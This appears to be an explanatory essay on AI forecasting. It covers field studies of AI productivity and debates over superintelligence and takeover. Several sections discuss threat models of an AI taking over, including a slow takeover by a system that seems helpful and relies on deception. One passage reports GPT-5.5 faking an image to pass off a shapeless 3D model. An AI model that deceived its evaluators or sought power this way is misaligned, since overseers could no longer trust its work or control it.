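Some forecasts continue past the explosion and predict molecular machines, near-light-speed spacecraft, or swarms of solar collectors around the sun. Epoch AI researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that such predictions often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technologies are to build. They propose "exploratory engineering", which means working out what a technology requires and stating any assumptions about AI.

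The missing analysis could change the forecast dates considerably. Suppose a new kind of power station takes ten years to design and twenty years to build. An AI system that designed it in an afternoon would reduce the total from thirty years to twenty. To reduce it much further, the system would also have to speed up construction, and a forecaster would need to explain how.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that even AI far superior to people in general may not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They still worry because some dangers require building very little. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

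## Field studies: what test performance becomes in real settings

The growth models require an estimate of how much improvements in AI add to real work, and benchmark scores don't provide one. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to measure this by studying programmers, laboratory novices and AI agents on realistic work. Most of them found smaller gains than one would expect from test scores, and one found a loss.

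### Why a benchmark is a closed setting

Benchmark designers choose the tasks in advance, fix the scoring rule and give every model the same problems. In a programming test, a model might get a description of a bug and pass if the repaired program produces the right outputs. The test doesn't require working out which of fifty bugs matters most to customers, or persuading a colleague to accept the repair. Nobody reacts to the repair during the test, whereas colleagues in an office might see it and change their minds about what they wanted.

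Even tests made from paid work are closed in this way. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score therefore wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

People who treat a test as closed can also underestimate its effects. In 2026, several tests that operators had assumed were isolated from real systems were not, so the models affected more than the tests were meant to measure.

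When AI does worse at work than in tests, there are at least three possible explanations. Suppose the car insurer's AI system gets 90% of claims right in a test but settles only 40% of them in the office:

- The system may lack an ability that the test didn't require, such as noticing that two drivers have told the same story.
- The surrounding process may be the bottleneck, because a manager still has to sign every payment.
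- The insurer may have used an older system than the one now on sale.

If the system lacks an ability, better training could close the gap. If the manager is what holds up claims, even a perfect system wouldn't settle more of them until the insurer changed its rules. If the system was simply old, the gap may already have closed. These explanations can overlap, since the manager might stop checking small payments once the system made fewer mistakes.

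### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR ran the best-known trial with AI models from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

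This result is more likely to reflect gaps in what the models knew than delays by colleagues, because the developers recorded only their own time on each task. The developers knew their projects very well, and much of what they knew probably wasn't written down where a model could read it. But the trial doesn't separate the effect of poor suggestions from the time spent writing instructions and checking the output.

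The 19% figure is out of date, since it describes tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) reports these results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, says the estimate for the returning developers was essentially unchanged, apparently because it misread −18% as a slowdown.

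METR doesn't trust the new estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further.

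A few tasks of that kind can change the result substantially. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight would take five hours each by hand, and AI would save 5% of that time. The other two would take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. Using AI for all ten would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of almost half. If the developer kept the two long tasks out of the study, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

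METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster. Old models are thus a good explanation for at least part of the 2025 slowdown. The follow-up also shows how an open setting can spoil a measurement. Random assignment would have worked if better AI had not changed the developers' habits.

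### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose to measure productivity in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

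AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, they found a gain of about 1.5 times. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI from other methods range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest aren't clearly different from zero. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

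The records give unusually good evidence of a bottleneck in human review. A colleague normally reads each change before it is merged. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with a human comment therefore rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer evidently did about as much careful reading as before. The company handled the rest through AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, and through approvals without comment.

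It isn't clear how this affected quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse, but that measure misses many faults. *Vibe Coding* cites records from the firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. These records can't show that AI caused the faults, but they make it harder to dismiss the concern that AI lowers quality.

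The models also seem to have lacked some ability or knowledge. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A shortage of reviewers wouldn't obviously slow work on old code more than work on new code. The pattern also fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. But he and his colleagues warn that the newer repositories use more modern technology, so age may not be what matters.

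The researchers couldn't tell how much the age of the models mattered. Output rose after each of the three important model releases during the study, but when the researchers tested a made-up release in August 2025, they found an equally large effect. Developers were using AI more every month, which would make almost any date look important. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and doubled from its original level only after about nine months of use. The increase might come from practice, better models, or productive people using AI more. In any of these cases, a study that lasts a few weeks could miss most of the gain.

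The company put no limits on its developers' AI use and wanted the project to succeed, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect.

### From lines of code to software people use

A merged pull request is only one step towards software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through the later steps as well. Their data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

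| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

A developer with these tools therefore makes 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, put it together and decide when it is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, far below the threshold of 1 in the growth models. In a single step where the two have equal shares, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. Their full model has several steps, and agents help with more than one,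 so the total gain can be larger.

But the elasticity isn't independent evidence of a bottleneck, since the researchers estimated it from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. The gains would also shrink if the models wrote long-winded code or added features nobody needed. In that case the models would lack the ability to judge what is worth writing, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure software quality only indirectly. A company could help settle the question by doubling its review staff for some projects and seeing whether releases rose.

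Newer tools brought larger gains. Tools that complete lines raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by 10% with the first generation of tools and by 30% with all three. So the human part of the process limits the gains but doesn't block them, and estimates from the early tools are already too low.

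For the last step, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them, and a larger share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If people's time limits total use, a model that wrote flawless apps wouldn't necessarily increase it, and no programming benchmark would show this.

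Some researchers draw more optimistic conclusions from counts of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, accepts that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but he calculates from several economic models that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 in the table is a reason to doubt that. But a program that runs an experiment doesn't need to attract customers, so research may keep more of the gain than commercial software does.

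### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI has advanced furthest in programming, where almost everything a programmer handles is text on a computer. Laboratory biology is a harder test because someone has to do the work by hand. Benchmarks made AI look very capable here too, because leading models had outscored experts on questions about laboratory procedures and about what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

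Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical laboratory work with or without mid-2025 language models. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure of success.

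The trial makes a very large effect from the models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. If the groups were equal in size and one in ten people succeeded without a model, even a doubling to one in five wouldn't have been statistically significant.

The result also fits each of the three explanations. The models couldn't see or feel what the novices were doing, and knowing the steps of a procedure doesn't provide the manual skill to carry them out. Communication between the novices and the models may also have limited performance, because a beginner may not notice that something has gone wrong or know which details to mention when asking for help. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that benchmarks don't show whether novices can get expert answers from a model and apply them. Finally, the models were from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about newer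 ones.

Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the novices' failures to the same models in an expert's words. If the models then gave good advice, the problem was mainly in how the novices used them. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much the age of the original models mattered.

### Agents that work alone

When agents do a whole project alone, no overworked colleague holds them up, so a failure is more likely to come from the agents. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used this approach for research, the activity on which the growth models depend. They took two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then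 graded the agents' work.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. An outdated model is unlikely to be the reason, because the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which was recent at the time, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the agents lack an ability, probably the judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

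The study is small, though, and two papers can't represent all of AI research. An author who has spent months on a question may also judge an answer too harshly if it takes a different approach. The agents worked without the supervisors and seminars that help human researchers drop bad ideas. Letting an experienced researcher talk to the agents for half an hour a day would show how much of the failure came from working alone.

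*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work. It uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, floor plans and data analyses. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 240 projects, which took people a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human experts compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a "reasonable client" would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

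When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, so the original figure is out of date. Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the testers also improved the software around the models and added a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result. They raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

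Even so, the agents fail on more than four-fifths of the projects, with no human reviewer to slow them down. In the first round of tests, 46% of failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. In some, the design of a house changed from one view to the next. These failures suggest that the agents lack some abilities. Agents were no worse at projects that took people longer, contrary to what METR's time horizons would lead us to expect. They could finish some long programming jobs in minutes but couldn't transcribe a piece of music.

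The index also shows how much a score can depend on who assigns it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched the human one. It then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, although human experts had accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was a shapeless mass. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

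The Remote Labor Index is itself partly closed. It leaves out physical work, jobs whose results take a long time to judge, and work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring. The share of all freelance work that AI could do may therefore be lower than 15.8%. But the lack of client contact can also make agents look worse than they would be in practice. About 18% of the early failures involved technical problems such as empty or corrupt files, and a real client might have asked the agent to resend the file.

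## What each conception predicts, and how the predictions have fared

The field studies describe what AI did in 2025 and 2026. Forecasters who look further ahead disagree about what kind of future to expect, and most describe one of four: a single system far more capable than humans, a pool of services, a society of people and AI agents, or a technology that spreads slowly. A conception of intelligence can make one of these easier to believe, but each forecast also depends on premises about goals, money or politics.

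### A single system far above humans

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made this future widely known. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, would take over the world and kill everyone. The journalist Timothy Lee divides their argument into three steps in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*: people are on a path to superhuman AI, such AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses this power well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change to be fast. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

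The reductive conception makes this future easier to believe, because a system that rises on a single scale gets better at biology, persuasion and strategy together. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the argument also requires that the system pursue goals, that those goals be very bad for people, and that the system be able to overpower humanity.

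Grace doubts that being cleverer than a person is enough for the last of these. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to match it alone. She still guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. She considers a catastrophe a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

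### A pool of services

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that people who ask what "the AI" will do to us misunderstand what intelligence is. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, published on AI Prospects, he observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. These abilities can be separate, since someone with severe amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing new. People normally learn while they act, but developers can train and test a model, then release a fixed version. Different models already design proteins, solve geometry problems and write text, and each can run in millions of copies. To Drexler, this looks like a pool of resources that shows no sign of merging into one being.

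Drexler's future requires that independent agents have little advantage over services. It doesn't require the holistic conception, since he readily discusses AI at a superintelligent level. He concedes that powerful agents are possible and would be a security problem, but he thinks they would add surprisingly little value. Customers seem to like the agents available so far. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Drexler could reply that Claude Code works on tasks that people give it and doesn't retrain itself on the job.

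### A society of people and agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the vision of a "single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong. They hold that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational" and has grown when individuals formed new kinds of groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next step to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, which could copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. They want institutions that give these agents defined roles, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom, and government AI systems to audit companies' AI systems.

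Part of their evidence comes from inside individual models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, their written reasoning often resembles a debate in which several people question and correct one another. Evans and his co-workers tested the effect of this structure by deliberately encouraging it, and report that it helps cause the models' higher accuracy. But one network produces all the voices, so the result is equally consistent with a single mind that argues with itself.

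They also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of an agent society. It is a poor example because, according to *Autoreflection* (2026), reporters learned within days that people could control accounts and pose as agents, and that humans seeking attention were behind many of the site's AI manifestos and cult leaders.

Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't rule out the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A society of agents could become more powerful than all of humanity without any one agent being especially clever. Evans and colleagues also sometimes compare amounts of intelligence themselves, as when they describe the grain system as "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe.

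### A technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting a small effect. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the building of products with it, their adoption by the first users, and later changes in how everyone works. Each stage takes time, and a test of a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The GitHub study, in which developers wrote far more code but released only 30% more software, fits this account well.

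The view of AI as a normal technology doesn't assume that AI will stay weak. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect company heads to leave most of their big decisions to AI. Someone could therefore believe that intelligence lies on a single scale, expect machines to surpass humans on it, and still expect slow change.

The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, AI as Normal Technology, reasonably asks what could refute the thesis if fast and slow adoption, and large and small harms, all count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a later guide on AI as Normal Technology that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

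The table lists the main premises behind the four futures.

| Future | Premise about intelligence | Other premises |
|---|---|---|
| One system far above humans | One system can have all the abilities that bring power | It pursues harmful goals, and neither rivals nor slow experiments stop it |
| Pool of services | Separate skills are enough for most work | Independent agents offer little extra value |
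| Society of people and agents | Groups can do what no member could | No single system or owner gets far ahead |
| Slowly spreading technology | Hardly any | Products, habits and laws change more slowly than models |

### Does a superintelligence need experiments?

Lee expects AI to surpass human intelligence, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can design a model to follow human values reliably. He rejects their second step, that superhuman intelligence brings enormous power, and thinks their own argument undermines it. They argue that developers grow AI models rather than design them, and that nobody can predict the results of such a process. They compare it to evolution, which might never produce a peacock's tail again if it were rerun. Lee replies that living things, wars and elections are just as unpredictable, so even a superintelligence would have to learn by trial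 and error, which is slow.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had made much the same objection eight years earlier. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." In his example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly's example is overstated, because old data can contain answers that nobody has found. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, without a new experiment for each protein. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so computation replaced new experiments in a field where people had already done a great many.

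A superintelligence could also run experiments in parallel. Fifty one-week experiments that don't depend on each other's results would then take a week instead of almost a year. Causing harm may also take much less understanding than Lee supposes, since it is possible to shut down a power station without being able to repair it.

Another reply gives up the claim about speed. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post against Kelly, admits that explosive growth in the physical world requires some complicated assumptions. It suggests that an AI system that seemed helpful could instead take years to gain power. Lee's argument has little force against this version, although a slow takeover would also give people more time to notice it.

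Lee also objects to the comparison with chess, in which computers beat everyone. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, whereas an AI system trying to take over would start with far less than governments and companies already have. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win World War II, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. Lee adds that a person can easily avoid humiliation by a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He thinks the important question is whether the best AI will become much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI.

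So far the second-best model has been close behind the best. In 2025 the AI Futures Project assumed the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of the others, but it later put the lead among top American companies at 0 to 2 months. However, a model's advice is useful only if the model is trustworthy. If developers can't reliably give models the goals they want, as Lee accepts, the second-best model may have the same faults as the best. Grace also notes that AI agents acting alone will probably do better than people with AI tools when events move quickly, which would be a problem in a cyberattack.

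Lee objects to a closed model of the world, in which reasoning alone determines what happens. He can do so without questioning the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale.

### Who fears what

Oldenburg and colleagues claim that the two conceptions lead to different fears. Realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity, worry about a superintelligence with goals of its own. Pluralists, who see many kinds of intelligence, worry about harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation.

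The claim that researchers' conceptions of intelligence are linked to the risks they worry about is partly true by construction. Oldenburg and colleagues' table of signs of a researcher's conception includes the risks that the researcher focuses on, so anyone who sorts researchers with the whole table will find some link. A fair test would sort researchers by the other signs and then ask which risks worry them. Oldenburg and colleagues give examples instead, and grant that many researchers worry about both kinds of risk.

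The writers in this section fit the pattern only loosely. Lee and Drexler talk freely about superintelligence but don't expect it to take over. The blog post against Kelly says we can do without an abstract definition of intelligence and count only the skills that help an agent influence the world, yet it treats a takeover as a serious danger. Kelly is a thorough pluralist who dismisses the idea of a takeover, but his essay mostly welcomes strange new minds and hardly mentions local harms.

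Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who predicts a society of agents with two coauthors, is even harder to classify. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, he writes that humanity is "already collectively superintelligent" and that no threshold separates today's AI from general AI. He also believes that networks trained on different tasks end up learning the same universal representation, a realist idea. One danger he describes is a nuclear explosion in space that destroys a country's electronics. Masses of people then die because their cities can't work without computers, so the harm isn't local, but it doesn't come from a superintelligence either.

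Oldenburg and colleagues extend the claim to law, expecting realists to support rules based on what a model can do and pluralists to support rules based on how people use it. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the second kind. But the Act also places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

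People's conceptions of intelligence probably have some link to their fears about AI, because a person who doubts that intelligence is one thing has less reason to expect a machine that surpasses us at everything. But someone's conception is not a reliable guide to what they fear.

### Danger and the single scale

Severe danger doesn't require a single scale. Suppose we rate a system on ten skills, with 1 as the level of a human expert. It scores 0.1 on nine of them and 5 on breaking into computers. Its average is

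$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + 5}{10} = 0.59$$

which is well below the human level, and a strict pluralist would refuse to calculate an average at all. The system could still help a criminal shut down hospitals across a country. Superhuman skill at designing viruses could be worse.

A takeover by the system itself would need a wider set of skills, probably including planning, deception and acquiring money and machines. But the list could be quite short, and needn't include reading clocks or appreciating music. Evidence that AI's abilities are jagged is therefore reassuring only if the gaps are in skills that matter for gaining power.

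A single scale does not imply danger either. Chess ratings put programs far above every human player, and nobody fears the programs. A high score on a general scale would be more worrying, but the danger would still depend on what the system does with its ability. Grace imagines a system that tidies a house through a huge number of fixed reactions, such as walking north whenever it is in the hallway. It might do this very well without ever looking for new ways to keep the house tidy, let alone buying the other houses on the street.

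Grace also applies the standard argument to corporations. They pursue goals, can do things that no individual could, and don't share all our values. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, but we mostly manage the problems they cause. The comparison is imperfect because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. She answers that the argument about AI should then include such differences instead of relying on intelligence alone.

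### The sceptics' record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was AI's best-known early critic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people rely on a sense of the whole situation in ways that step-by-step programs don't. He later argued that they also rely on their bodies. The 1965 report included his observation that no chess program could play even at an amateur level. In 1967 he lost to one, but he insisted that he had described only the programs of 1965.

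Dreyfus was more accurate about the optimists' timing. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus also doubted that programmers could write down everyday knowledge as rules, and that approach largely failed. But Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is not how people play. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess but wrong to infer much from it about what machines could do.

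Kelly wrote in 2017 that a general system can't outperform specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. Results in mathematics have since contradicted this. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later Gemini Deep Think, a general system, achieved a gold-medal score without translation or extra time. In chess, however, specialised programs still easily beat language models, so neither kind of system is always better.

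*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs we know about come largely from biology. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. If our neurons were much smaller, they would fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, which isn't the same as being good at technology. A computer has none of these problems, and it might switch between styles of thinking that interfere with each other in a person. The post adds that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which seems to contradict the idea that more of one ability means less of another.

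The biological part of this reply is convincing, but it shows only that our limits needn't apply to machines, not how far away their own limits are. The argument from correlations is weaker. Expensive cars tend to be both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, but a designer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a better engine and better seats.

Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence by any measure. The time horizons METR measures have since grown exponentially, though the same progress looks close to a straight line on other scales. But his claim that no single machine could beat an average person at everything is still true.

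Mitchell's 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many people expected. Chatbots that could hold a long conversation reached the public the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but robots that can do general housework are still rare. Mitchell set no dates, so these advances don't strictly refute her.

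Oldenburg and colleagues report that her examples of supposed "first steps" towards general intelligence included Deep Blue and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside games, as she would have predicted. But GPT-2 now looks much more like a first step, since OpenAI made far more capable models by enlarging and refining the same basic design. Nobody has shown that this approach leads to general intelligence, but it has produced much more progress than her comparison with a monkey climbing a tree suggests.

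### The extrapolators' record

People who extend current trends have also made checkable predictions. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was working with Kokotajlo on his next forecast, so Alexander isn't a neutral judge.

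That forecast was *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The level of detail matters because a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

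In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the story, graded its predictions for 2025. For each number it asked how fast the world was moving compared with the story, and it put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but the group considers this a worse guide, because nearly half of those predictions are about computing power. Some of the individual results were:

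| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | Reached by October |
| A larger speed-up of AI research | Behind schedule |

In the first row, the score rose 2.5 points from its starting level of 72%, far less than the 13 points predicted in the story. Part of the shortfall may be due to flaws in the test, because an audit later found that many tasks in this programming test rejected correct programs.

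The grade for the speed-up of research may be too harsh. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that it wrote the story before METR's trial with open-source developers and set its estimate for early 2025 too high. It estimated that the speed-up at the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. The time-horizon grade depends on which of two curves you use, because the team's published graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on the corrected curve and 0.66 times as fast as on the published one.

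Newer information is somewhat more favorable to the story. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders says that revenue is now further ahead of the prediction and that valuation is about on trend. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which the group published in August, explains that the group now gives the most weight in forecasting dates to how much AI speeds up coding. Nobody has measured this speedup well, and the group concedes that time horizons are easier to measure, but it considers the speedup more closely tied to full automation than time horizons or revenue are.

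At 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Nobody will be able to grade the most important part of the scenario for some time.

Company leaders' forecasts have been less accurate. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AI to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early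 2027?* gives about a 6% chance.

Extrapolators can also be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast compared the computing power needed for advanced AI with that of biological systems such as the brain. Scott Alexander later concluded, in a passage quoted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times at the second. Her estimate came mainly from research on an old image-recognition task where most of the easy improvements had already happened.

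### What surveys of forecasters add

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. It points out that a forecaster could still expect fast progress on benchmarks and expect human-level AI to arrive late, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

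In a survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated revenue, predicting only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined total. People who distrust benchmarks usually expect the opposite pattern, in which test scores rise faster than practical use. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, but customers evidently found more reasons to pay than forecasters had foreseen.

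### Few predictions test the conception itself

In most of these cases, something other than a conception of intelligence could explain why the prediction succeeded or failed.

| Year | Claim | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Specialised systems will beat general ones | Wrong in mathematics, right in chess | Companies invested far more in general models |
| 2020 | Algorithms will improve by 30% a year | About 200% | The estimate came from an easy task |
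| 2021 | Conversational companions are very hard to build | Widely available within two years | Companies trained much larger models on more data |
| 2025 | 85% on a programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | The test had serious flaws |
| 2025 | AI will speed up AI research more | Behind schedule | The starting estimate was too high |

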